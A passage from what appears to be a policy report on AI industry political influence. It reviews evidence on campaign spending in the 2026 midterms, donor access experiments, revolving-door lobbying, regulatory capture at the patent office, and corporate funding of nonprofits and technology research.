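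Most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Republicans did badly generally that night. Democrats won control of Congress, and voter anger over data centres contributed, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million, or the source of the money might have hurt her.

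### What the Bores primary can and cannot tell

The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

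Bores finished second in the primary. On the night of 23 June, the local CBS station projected that Micah Lasher, another state legislator, had won (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026).

Leading the Future could cite this as proof that opposing it is dangerous, while someone else could cite the same race as proof that AI money is useless, since the side with almost twice as much money lost. To judge either claim, we would need to estimate how Bores would have done if neither network had spent anything, and we can't do that from a single election. Perhaps the attacks cost him the seat and Public First's advertising only reduced their effect. He may also have been a minor candidate whom the fight made famous. Bores himself told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

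It is also unclear whether the result moved policy in Leading the Future's direction, since Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. The network gained little if it wanted a member less inclined to regulate. Who won the seat would hardly matter if the aim was to frighten legislators elsewhere, but evidence of that effect would have to come from how those legislators behaved afterwards.

### Do donors get better access?

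Comparing many politicians instead of one does not remove the problem. Interest groups give to legislators who already agree with them, and legislators like meeting groups they agree with, so contributions and meetings would be correlated even if contributions had no effect. The bias can also run the other way. If a group gives mostly to legislators whose support is uncertain, its contributions may look less effective than they were.

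Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, sought support for a bill to ban a chemical by asking 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen local members each. These were the offices of all the representatives of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill.

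Everyone CREDO recruited for the meetings had donated to political campaigns, but only some offices learned this. Kalla and Broockman sorted the representatives into groups of three with similar voting records, seniority and districts, and randomly chose one office in each group to receive an email describing the attendees as "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email with "local constituents" instead. The emails gave no names and did not say that anyone had donated to the representative.

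| Most senior person who met the group | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

Donors were therefore not much more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. The percentages are based on small numbers. The second row amounts to eight meetings among the 64 offices in the donor group and three among the 127 in the other. The results for senior staff remain statistically significant after a strict correction for making five comparisons, but a single test across all the ranks gives a borderline p-value of 0.05. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size could be quite different from the estimate.

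The experiment cannot show why the offices responded as they did. Staff may have hoped for contributions, or assumed that donors knew more about policy or cared more about the bill. It also provides almost no evidence about influence, because only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman plausibly expect the effect to be at least as large for wealthy corporate donors, who often hand over large cheques in person, but they did not test this.

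### Do companies gain when their candidates win?

If contributions bought valuable favours, a company's value should rise when a politician it funded wins office. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) tested this in *Quid Pro Quo?*, using data on nearly 3,000 firms and nearly 19,000 elections over more than three decades.

Fowler and colleagues studied very close elections in which a firm had funded only one of the candidates. Large, successful firms are better at picking winners, so comparing all firms that backed winners with all firms that backed losers would have been misleading. A few votes decided the close races, so firms whose candidate barely won should resemble firms whose candidate barely lost. The researchers compared the two groups' abnormal stock returns (the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain) in the days after the vote.

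The returns were nearly identical. An earlier version of the study covered 18,744 races from 1980 to 2010 and defined a close race as one within five per cent of a tie. It estimated that a victory by a candidate it had backed raised a firm's value by 0.05%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017). In their summary for the Cato Institute, the three researchers say they can reject any effect above 0.3%. They found no effect in Senate or governors' races alone, or among bigger or better-connected firms.

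Studying only close races leaves out some of the politicians most valuable to firms, such as committee chairs in safe seats. To widen the sample, the researchers used odds from the betting market InTrade for 119 Senate races between 2004 and 2010, and checked whether a firm's shares rose when its candidate's chances improved. Again they found no significant relationship. This test depends more than the close-race test on investors noticing small changes in the odds and pricing them correctly.

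A bound of 0.3% is small as a percentage, but it can still be a lot of money. The median firm in the earlier version was worth about $1 billion, so the researchers cannot rule out a gain of up to $3 million from one friendly politician. That firm gave only $3,750 per election cycle, so its return could be high even if the effect is too small to detect, as with the lobbying that Kang studied. The study does rule out the idea that funded politicians, on average, each deliver favours worth a substantial share of the company's value.

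Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used a similar method and reached a very different result. In close special elections, which fill seats between regular elections, the gap between firms that had backed winners and those that had backed losers was 1.7% to 6.8% of their value. Little else happens politically on the day of a special election, so a share's reaction is easier to attribute. But special elections are rare, and a few unusual firms can sway a small sample. The larger study deserves more weight as an estimate of the average, though it does not exclude big gains in particular cases.

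The 2020 study is hard to apply to AI, mainly because it measured contributions from company PACs, which the law caps at a few thousand dollars. It has little data from after 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed unlimited independent spending. Andreessen's $25 million is 2,500 times what a PAC can give one candidate in a cycle. He also gave it as an individual, to change policy for a whole industry. If he succeeded, many companies would benefit, including ones that gave nothing, so a comparison between donors and non-donors would miss the gain.

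### Why both findings can be true

A contribution benefits shareholders only if it buys access, the access changes what the politician does, and that changes policy in a way that profits the firm. The Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* quotes this sequence from the 2020 study and calls it a lot to expect from $10,000. The council is an association for corporate lobbyists and PAC managers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

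In the CREDO experiment, the word "donors" raised the chance of meeting a senior official by about 13 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that one such meeting in ten wins the legislator's help, and that this help changes the outcome one time in a hundred. If the policy is worth a tenth of the company's value, the expected gain is about 0.001% of that value, far too little for a study of share prices to detect.

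A close-election study could also miss the effect of donations because donors may get access even when their candidate loses. Congressional offices in the experiment favoured people who had donated, without knowing to whom. If access works this way, a company that funded the losing candidate can still get a meeting with the winner, who may hope for its money next time. The study would then find little or no difference between companies that backed winners and companies that backed losers, even if being a donor mattered a great deal.

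Evidence from donors' deaths also suggests that relationships matter more than recorded sums. Battaglini and Leone Sciabolazza found that when a top donor dies, the candidate becomes less likely to win later elections. Those who do win vote more closely with their party and concentrate on fewer policy areas. The size of the donor's own contributions does not explain these changes, which seem to come from losing the donor's fundraising and social networks. This is evidence that major donors affect what legislators do, but not that policy moved in the donors' favour.

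### Deterrence without spending

If a legislator abandons an AI bill for fear that a super PAC will spend against them, election spending records won't show it. Kalla and Broockman liken researchers who count only actual spending to police who conclude that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. Chamon and Kaplan (2013) called their account of such threats the "iceberg theory" of campaign contributions.

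The AI networks copied Fairshake's method, which was to build a very large fund, reward allies in both parties and punish opponents. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) described the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as aiming to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. In October Leading the Future reported $34 million in hand, and by 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races.

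But an unspent fund is weak evidence that the threat of spending it worked. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had held back because it had realised how unpopular AI was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Some candidates were evidently not afraid, since Lasher campaigned on AI safety while Leading the Future was spending millions against a rival with a record on the subject. Public First's $15 million for Bores also gave other legislators reason to think they might have help if they were attacked.

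Researchers could test for deterrence by comparing legislators who are seeking re-election with those who are retiring and so cannot lose a primary. If the threat works, members seeking re-election should have become less willing than retiring members to sponsor AI regulation after Leading the Future launched in August 2025, with no similar change on subjects the network ignores. The gap should have widened after Bores lost in June.

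It should also narrow after November. White argues that much of the crypto PACs' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which the midterms have damaged. Testing this requires comparing, within each party, members who are vulnerable to a challenger with members who are not. A simple count of AI bills in 2027 would not test it, because the new Democratic majority may introduce more of them anyway.

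An advocacy group could also run an experiment. It could send an accurate briefing on the super PACs' poor results to a random selection of state legislators, then compare how often briefed and unbriefed legislators sponsor AI bills. There are more than 7,000 state legislators, so the sample could be far larger than 191 offices. Many of them, like Bores, hope to run for Congress.

Share prices offer a rougher check. If the ability to spend on campaigns were itself very valuable to companies, a court ruling or law restricting it should lower the share prices of politically active firms, even those that had spent little. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined donor firms' share prices around major decisions of this kind and found no apparent effect. This is evidence against large, general gains from threatening to spend, though investors may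 have expected the decisions, and the study predates super PACs.

For a particular bill, the best evidence would be a message or sworn testimony showing that its sponsor withdrew it after a warning about campaign money. Legislators have strong reasons to give a different explanation in public.

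## Staff careers between government and industry

Companies can also gain access by hiring people who already have it. Staff move between government and the companies or lobbying firms that deal with it. This movement, called the revolving door, leaves public traces even when no agency regulates the industry. The best studies of Congress use these traces to measure what clients will pay for a lobbyist's connections. To test whether the prospect of a private-sector job changes an official's decisions, economists have needed an agency that makes thousands of comparable ones.

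### Building a record of careers

No single public file follows people into and out of the US government, so researchers combine several.

| Source | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying filings | Lobbyists' names, clients and earlier government posts | Some filers leave out earlier posts, and unregistered advisers do not appear |
| Congressional payroll records | Staff names, offices, job titles, dates and salaries | They stop when a person leaves Congress |
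| Ethics disclosures by senior executive-branch officials | Recent outside jobs, income, shareholdings and agreements about future work | Most junior staff do not file public forms, and officials stop filing after they leave |
| Professional directories and online profiles | Whole careers, including private jobs | People often write their own entries and can omit jobs |

Some agencies also collect notices from former staff who intend to represent a company before them. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop Revolving Door* cites a count of 789 such notices over five years from former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Some planned to do so within days of leaving the commission. Frontier AI has no regulator to collect such notices.

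A researcher has to decide whether the J. Smith who left a Senate office in December is the John Smith who registered as a lobbyist in March. Software compares the spelling of names, and the researcher checks likely pairs against middle names, employers and dates. This process can wrongly match different people who share a common name and miss people who use a nickname or change their surname. Dates can mislead too, because a former official may advise clients for months before registering.

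Random matching errors usually make an effect look smaller. If one in five supposedly connected lobbyists had never worked for the senator, a true 30% fall in revenue would look like a 24% fall. Non-random gaps in the data can distort results more. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found directory entries for only about 14,000 of the 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They downloaded the directory in 2009, so it covered under 40% of those active in the early years but around 65% of those active near the end of that period. The lobbyists it listed also had more experience and more work than those it left out.

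### When a senator leaves office

Between 1998 and 2008, former federal officials and staff made up about 42% of lobbyists at US lobbying firms and brought in 56% of the firms' revenue. Their connections might explain the difference, but so might their ability or the skills they learned in government.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated these explanations by studying former congressional staff who had become lobbyists and whose old boss then left Congress. When a senator retires, a lobbyist who used to work for that senator loses the link to a serving senator but keeps the same ability and knowledge of procedure.

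The researchers took revenue from lobbying firms' half-yearly reports, which do not divide a client's fee among the lobbyists they name. If four lobbyists shared a $40,000 contract, the main analysis credited each with the full $40,000. Dividing the fee equally gave very similar results. The study left out companies' in-house lobbyists, because a company's expenses do not reveal what any one employee is worth to it.

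In simplified form, the model is:

log(Rᵢₜ) = αᵢ + βPᵢₜ + θXᵢₜ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

- Rᵢₜ is the revenue of lobbyist i in half-year t.
- αᵢ is a constant for each lobbyist, which absorbs lasting differences in ability.
- Pᵢₜ is the number of the lobbyist's former bosses still in Congress.
- Xᵢₜ is the lobbyist's experience.
- γₜ captures whatever affected all former staff of the same party and chamber in that half-year, such as a change in which party controlled the Senate.
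- εᵢₜ is everything else.

The estimate of β, the value of a connection, comes from comparing the revenues of lobbyists who lost a connection with those of similar lobbyists who kept theirs. It is reliable if the two groups' revenues would have moved together had no connection been lost.

In Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' data, 88 lobbyists lost a connection to a senator and 145 lost one to a House member. Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when the senator they were connected to left office, or about $182,000 a year for a former staffer with median revenue. The estimated effect for House members was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Revenue had not been declining before senators left, but it dropped in the first half-year afterwards and was still 20% lower three years later.

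The loss also depended on the senator's power. Former staff lost 36% of their lobbying revenue if the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if the senator sat on Appropriations. Former staff of senators on neither committee had no detectable loss. Clients who were paying for general knowledge of Congress would have had little reason to care about the senator's committee.

The study estimates how much of former staff's revenue depends on one politician remaining in office. That revenue could come from access, such as a returned phone call, or from detailed knowledge of how the senator thinks, a kind of expertise that becomes obsolete the day the senator leaves. The remaining 76% of revenue can't be attributed to expertise alone, since former staff also know many other people in Congress.

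The 24% is a change in price, and the study did not measure any change in policy. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that clients benefited. Clients presumably expect something for their money, but that may be early warning of a bill or a meeting that changes nothing. The result is good evidence that access to powerful senators is scarce and valuable.

### Connections against expertise

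Bertrand and colleagues compared the two assets, connections and expertise. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally given to the politician's campaign. The median gift was only $500, so they treated it as a sign of an existing relationship rather than an attempt to buy one. This rough measure picked up only 40.5% of the links between former staff and their old bosses in the data of Blanes i Vidal and colleagues. A "specialist" was a lobbyist who did at least a quarter of their work, by value, on the same issue in every active year.

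When politicians changed committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to follow them to the new subject. If expertise alone decided what lobbyists worked on, a health lobbyist would stay with health when a friendly legislator moved to defence. Connected pairs of lobbyists and politicians took up between 17% and 77% more new issues in common than the average pair, depending on the statistical controls. Lobbyists connected to a politician of the other party did not follow.

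Party affiliation also provided indirect evidence that expertise matters. About 26% of the specialists connected to a typical politician belonged to the other party, compared with 17% of the non-specialists. A politician who wanted reliable information would have reason to cross party lines more often for specialists, because advisers with opposite biases can expose each other's exaggerations. A desire for favours alone would not obviously explain the difference.

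Clients paid more for connections than for expertise, however. A contract was worth 8–10% more if the team included someone connected to a politician who worked on the issue, and 3–5% more if it included a specialist in the issue. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated what each lobbyist added, specialists earned no premium. When spending on an issue rose, most of the newcomers were not specialists. The relabelling of technology lobbyists as AI lobbyists fits that pattern.

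A premium measures scarcity, though, so expertise can be useful even if it doesn't earn a large one. A client's own engineers may supply the expertise while the lobbyist arranges the meeting. "Specialist" here also means someone who works on a narrow range of issues, with or without technical training. A lawyer who had lobbied only on AI for five years would qualify without knowing how developers train a model.

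### Patent examiners and their future employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied decisions instead of prices, linking about a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later jobs. Nearly all the examiners who left to practise patent law joined law firms that file applications for inventors, not the inventors' own companies. The patent office publishes a roster of everyone licensed to do this work, with a unique number for each person, which made former examiners much easier to track between jobs than lobbyists.

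Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not pick strong applications from firms they liked. The lower estimates also account for some examiners being more generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications.

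An examiner might still have had an innocent reason to favour one firm, such as learning to respect its work. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by about 5 percentage points in the strictest version. These were places where they might have wanted to work.
- The effect was about 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak years, when firms were hiring less.
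- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office were not.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21–27% less often than others, though citations are only a rough measure of quality.

This is much stronger evidence of a changed decision than anything in the lobbying studies. It does not reveal any bargain, and Tabakovic and Wollmann think unspoken understandings are more likely. An examiner may avoid annoying a firm they will soon ask for a job. If the law firms did nothing to encourage this, it would not be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

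The prospect of a private job may affect officials differently at other agencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find capture, and that law firms defending companies against the SEC hired its tougher prosecutors. An official who wants a private job can impress employers by being strict.

Researchers cannot repeat the patent study for frontier AI because it requires many similar cases, each with a named official and a recorded result, and the few federal interventions so far do not provide them. If Congress creates a regulator, the law could require it to assign evaluators at random where possible, record who handled each case, and track where those evaluators work afterwards. Because there are so few frontier developers, researchers would need to study small decisions, such as individual test results and deadline extensions, to have enough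 cases.

### What the record shows for AI

Individual moves from Congress into AI lobbying are easy to find. Bloomberg Government reports that Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, now heads the AI policy practice at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI. Stewart Jeffries spent seven years as an antitrust lawyer for Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, worked for Google, and now runs a lobbying firm with Google, Amazon and Meta as clients. But former officials also work for industries with complaints against AI developers. Bob Goodlatte, who once chaired the Judiciary Committee, represents Disney and a publishers' association on AI.

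People have also moved from industry into government. Michael Kratsios, who was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, left the data company Scale AI to head the White House science office in 2025. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI. In 2024 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Commerce Department's present centre. In Britain, Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to a senior post at the government's AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, moved in the other direction and later joined Anthropic.

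In energy policy, which does have a regulator, Tanglis and O'Grady found former members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission working for data centre interests. Rich Glick, a former chairman, runs a consultancy that represents the Data Center Coalition in consultations on the largest US regional electricity market. The commission publishes its decisions, so a researcher could at least check how Glick and the other former members voted before they left.

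Systematic counts are rarer. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) lists former senior officials who joined companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Beaty compiled the list for a watchdog group that wants future Democratic administrations to avoid hiring them. An early version named 98 people. Later in August, the Revolving Door Project put the total at over 100, with 22 at OpenAI.

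The list does not show how many senior officials left the Biden administration in total or how many joined banks, law firms or universities, so readers cannot judge from it whether 100 is a lot. The 22 at OpenAI would also be more informative as a share of its senior or policy staff. Some people on the list may not have planned to leave, since the group acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out career officials.

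Other totals give a rough baseline. Of 6,430 directors and executive officers at S&P 500 companies, 495 (7.7%) had worked in government, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). Only 128 of the 495 had moved within the same sector. Former officials are far more common among lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady did not report how many of their 3,570 AI lobbyists had worked in government, but if the 42% rate from 1998–2008 still applied, there would be about 1,500. This estimate is very approximate because the rate covers only outside lobbying firms. Still, a list of even several hundred former officials lobbying on AI would not show that AI was unusual.

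The timing of the Biden officials' moves makes them harder to explain as companies simply buying access. Most colleagues of anyone hired after January 2025 had just lost power, so the Senate study suggests the new hires' connections should have been worth little. Companies may have wanted their knowledge, or may have been betting that their connections would be useful under the next Democratic administration.

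The change in control of Congress in January 2027 offers a better test. Bertrand and colleagues found that Republican lobbyists earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones when Republicans held both Congress and the White House. If clients also pay for connections when they lobby on AI, revenue should move from former aides of outgoing Republican committee chairs to former aides of the Democrats who replace them. Firms that employ both will make the result harder to interpret, because a contract that names lobbyists from both parties may keep its value whichever party is in control. At TwinLogic Strategies, for example, Elizabeth Frazee used to work for Goodlatte, a Republican, and her partner Greg Barnes used to work for the Judiciary Committee's Democrats.

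### Cédric O and Mistral

The best-known European case is that of Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI developer founded in 2023. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives criticised the draft AI Act. That November, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models (the general-purpose systems that Mistral builds) and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct.

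O's activity and financial interest are clear, and as a former minister he presumably had access to his old colleagues. His influence is much less certain. The French government wanted a national AI champion and had its own reasons to protect Mistral. Germany and Italy took the same position, although O had served in neither government, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. The final act kept binding duties for general-purpose models but made them lighter for many open models, so the three governments got only part of what they wanted.

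French law lets an ethics authority review private-sector jobs that former ministers take within three years of leaving office. The review can show that O worked for Mistral, but not what he asked officials to do. To trace his influence, a researcher would need to know what policy French officials favored before Mistral existed and whether that changed after he contacted them.

### Do governments need people from industry?

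Officials can reasonably defend hiring from AI companies because governments need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. A government that refused to hire them would depend even more on what the companies chose to tell it.

The lobbying and patent studies hardly test this defence, because they follow people leaving government and the defence is about people coming in. The patent study offers it some indirect support. Patents approved by examiners who eventually left received about 6–9% more citations from later patents than those approved by their colleagues, except when the applicant was a future or likely employer. These examiners may have been better at the job in general but worse when they had an interest in the outcome.

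The defence is stronger for some posts than for others. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon takes technical skill that is hard to find outside industry. Deciding whether to require such tests is a political judgement, and experience at an AI company is useful for that but not essential. Several of the lobbyists Bloomberg Government describes are lawyers and former committee aides, so the need for engineers does little to explain why clients hire them.

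Given the right records, researchers could look for the following.

| What to observe | If expertise explains it | If favour explains it |
|---|---|---|
| An official's treatment of a former or likely future employer | Similar to its treatment by other officials | More lenient than its treatment by other officials |
| Models that officials from industry approve | Fewer faults come to light later | More faults come to light later, especially in models from connected companies |
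| A company's access after its ex-official's old boss leaves office | Little change | A quick fall |
| The work companies give to former officials | Testing, security and compliance | Contact with their old offices |

Comparing one company with another would miss favour towards the whole industry. An official who expects to return to the AI industry but does not know which company will hire them may be lenient to every AI company, as the patent examiners were to firms near their future employers. Researchers would therefore also need to compare officials from industry with officials from universities or the civil service who handled similar cases.

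Cooling-off periods, which bar former officials from certain work for a time, might reduce favouritism. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think they could make lobbying much less attractive to congressional staff, whose connections may lapse while they wait. Tabakovic and Wollmann are more cautious about applying them to agency staff, because a ban on the best private jobs may discourage talented people from joining the agency. That risk is probably greatest for AI testers, who can already earn far more in industry. A narrower rule would bar testers from cases involving a recent employer or a company with which they are discussing a job.

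## Money for think tanks, academics and charities

Companies can also shape policy advice by funding people they do not employ. Officials often treat professors, think tanks and charities as a check on what industry tells them, so they may find an argument more convincing from one of these sources than from the company that stands to gain. As with campaign contributions, donors tend to fund people who already agree with them, which makes it hard for researchers to measure the money's influence.

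### Changing the advice without changing anyone's mind

Suppose ten economists study whether licensing AI developers would slow innovation, and three conclude that it would. If a company funds only those three, they can hire assistants, publish more papers and speak at more conferences. A congressional aide will then come across their view more often in the research, even though none of the ten has changed their mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection" and gives an example from cardiology. Drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and with that funding these scientists often became prominent in the field.

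Funders can also choose which questions researchers study. In 1986 the US tobacco industry's research council boasted of spending more than $130 million and supporting nearly 2,600 scientific papers. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), most of the council's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people who controlled the grants, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Much of the research it funded was good. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a similar pattern when technology companies fund studies of how users spread misinformation, which draw attention away from the design of the platforms.

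Technology companies have another advantage in that they hold the data. A scientist who studies air pollution can put a sensor on a roof, but one who studies a social network or a chatbot often needs records that only the company has. In one current project, Meta is giving four outside laboratories data about its teenage users but not the specific posts those teenagers saw. A careful laboratory could then find little harm simply because it couldn't check for harm from particular kinds of post.

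None of this requires a secret deal or a dishonest researcher. A company can even promote an academic without paying them, by publicising a favourable paper the academic wrote independently.

### Company grants and comments on federal rules

The best evidence on charities comes from the public comments that US agencies collect on proposed rules. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether nonprofits comment differently after a company gives them money.

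The researchers started with 1,397 large US companies, 532 of which had charitable foundations. These foundations must list every grant above $5,000 on a public tax form. The researchers matched the grants to comments that 892 of the companies and about 11,000 nonprofits filed between 2003 and 2016.

In 2010, for example, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve poorer families' access to housing and credit. The next year, the bank and the institute both warned that parts of a proposed mortgage rule would stop some people from borrowing or buying a home. Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse either of deception, and Greenlining's mission gave it a reason of its own to object.

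To find out whether such cases form a pattern, they estimated this model:

CC(f,g,t) = βD(f,g,t) + δ(f,g) + δ(t) + ε(f,g,t)

- CC is 1 if firm f and nonprofit g commented on the same rule in year t, and 0 otherwise.
- D is 1 if the firm's foundation gave to the nonprofit in that year or the year before.
- δ(f,g) is a constant for each pair, which absorbs any lasting overlap in their interests.
- δ(t) captures whatever affected all pairs in that year.
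- ε is everything else.

A drug company and a health charity will often comment on the same rules whether or not the company funds the charity. The constant for each pair accounts for this, so β reflects only the difference between years when the pair had a recent grant and years when it did not.

In an average year, 0.175% of possible firm-nonprofit pairs commented on the same rule. A recent grant raised this by 0.133 percentage points, or 76%. The increase was 46% in a stricter version that allowed for any firm or nonprofit being unusually active in a particular year. These relative increases are large, but the event is rare, so even the higher estimate means only about one extra case for every 750 pairs with a recent grant.

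The team also used software to compare the wording of comments on the same rule. The software turned each comment into a list of numbers based on its words, with extra weight for words that few other comments used, and then measured how close two lists were.

| Question | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do firm and nonprofit comment on the same rule more often after a grant? | 46–76% more often | The event is very rare |
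| Are their comments more alike? | Closer by 3–7% of a standard deviation | Several versions are only borderline significant |
| Do their comments match more closely in tone? | No detectable change | The test relied on a list of negative words from finance |
| If a recent recipient also comments, is the agency's discussion of the final rule closer to the firm's comment? | Closer by 11–16% of a standard deviation | An agency may discuss an argument in order to reject it |
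| Does the agency then name the firm more often? | 33% more often | The estimate covers only agencies that usually name commenters |

The finding about shared rules is the most convincing, partly because of when the grants were made. In the strictest version of the analysis, grants made in the year after a comment were not associated with it. If shared interests alone explained the pattern, later grants should have predicted comments about as well as earlier ones. The evidence on wording is weaker. The test of tone makes it unlikely that recipients used their donors' vocabulary to argue against them, but it gives no sign that grants brought donors' and recipients' attitudes to a rule closer together.

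Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or a firm may look for nonprofits that already agree with it about a new rule and pay for the staff time they need to comment. Including a constant for each pair of firm and nonprofit removes the effect of long-standing agreement between them, and another test compared similar firms and nonprofits commenting to the same agency. Neither method can rule out that a firm notices a nonprofit agrees with it on one new rule and funds the nonprofit in time for it to comment. In both cases, officials who do not know about the grant may wrongly think that two independent organisations reached the same view and both cared enough to comment.

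Individual cases show that some nonprofits change their position for money. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014, when the donations doubled, it filed comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying materials. Its director later said the money had clearly depended on supporting the utilities. The NAACP's St Louis branch lost its grant from Peabody Coal after criticising coal to the federal environment agency. Such cases became public because journalists or campaigners went looking for them, so they do not show how common the practice is.

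Most corporate charity probably has no political purpose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated, but that amount is still 2.5 times what company PACs gave.

There are several reasons not to apply the *Hall of Mirrors* estimates directly to AI think tanks. Research and policy groups commented more than other nonprofits but seemed to respond less to grants, although the evidence for the weaker response is marginal. The study also leaves out direct gifts from companies or their executives, because no public record covers them. Nobody could repeat the study for frontier AI at present, because no agency is writing rules for it. Federal requests for comment on AI plans provide some comments to analyze, but there is no final rule to compare them with.

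### Company money in technology research

Before the present AI boom, Abdalla and Abdalla read the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to count how many had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52%) had received one. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had.

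Companies were funding AI researchers in general, with no sign of a special effort to fund ethicists. The second percentage has drawn attention because it suggests that companies pay the people who are supposed to criticise them, but in Abdalla and Abdalla's counts the share is also 58% for everyone who worked on AI (48 of 83).

Both percentages also leave out many professors. The websites of 118 of the 267 professors had too little information to settle the question, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. One listed award was enough for a "yes", but a "no" required a CV that looked complete, so 52% is probably too high. The study did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academia. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release the internal documents that revealed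 their intentions, and nothing comparable has happened to technology companies.

Most of the evidence linking funding to different research results comes from other industries. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite reviews showing that studies funded by drug and device makers reported greater effectiveness than other studies, and that reviewers with soda industry money were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. For technology, they rely on examples of how a study's design can affect its conclusion. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to well-being, they accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. A study of the 2020 election by Meta and outside academics applied a stricter standard. It estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value to 0.076,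 which the study treated as not significant.

The same result would have counted as an effect under the standard used for well-being. This does not show that anyone chose the thresholds to protect Meta, because correcting for many tests is good practice and the well-being study may have been too lenient. But the difference is a reason for readers to know who made these choices, and Meta had to approve all the experimental designs in the election project.

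Readers often cannot find out who paid, either. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who have received its grants or fellowships, but a search of a large publications database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. The comparison is rough because it counts people on one side and papers on the other, and some awards may never have led to a paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found papers that named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes other ties that a funding statement can miss, such as joint posts at a company and a university.

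### What AI companies gave in 2025 and 2026

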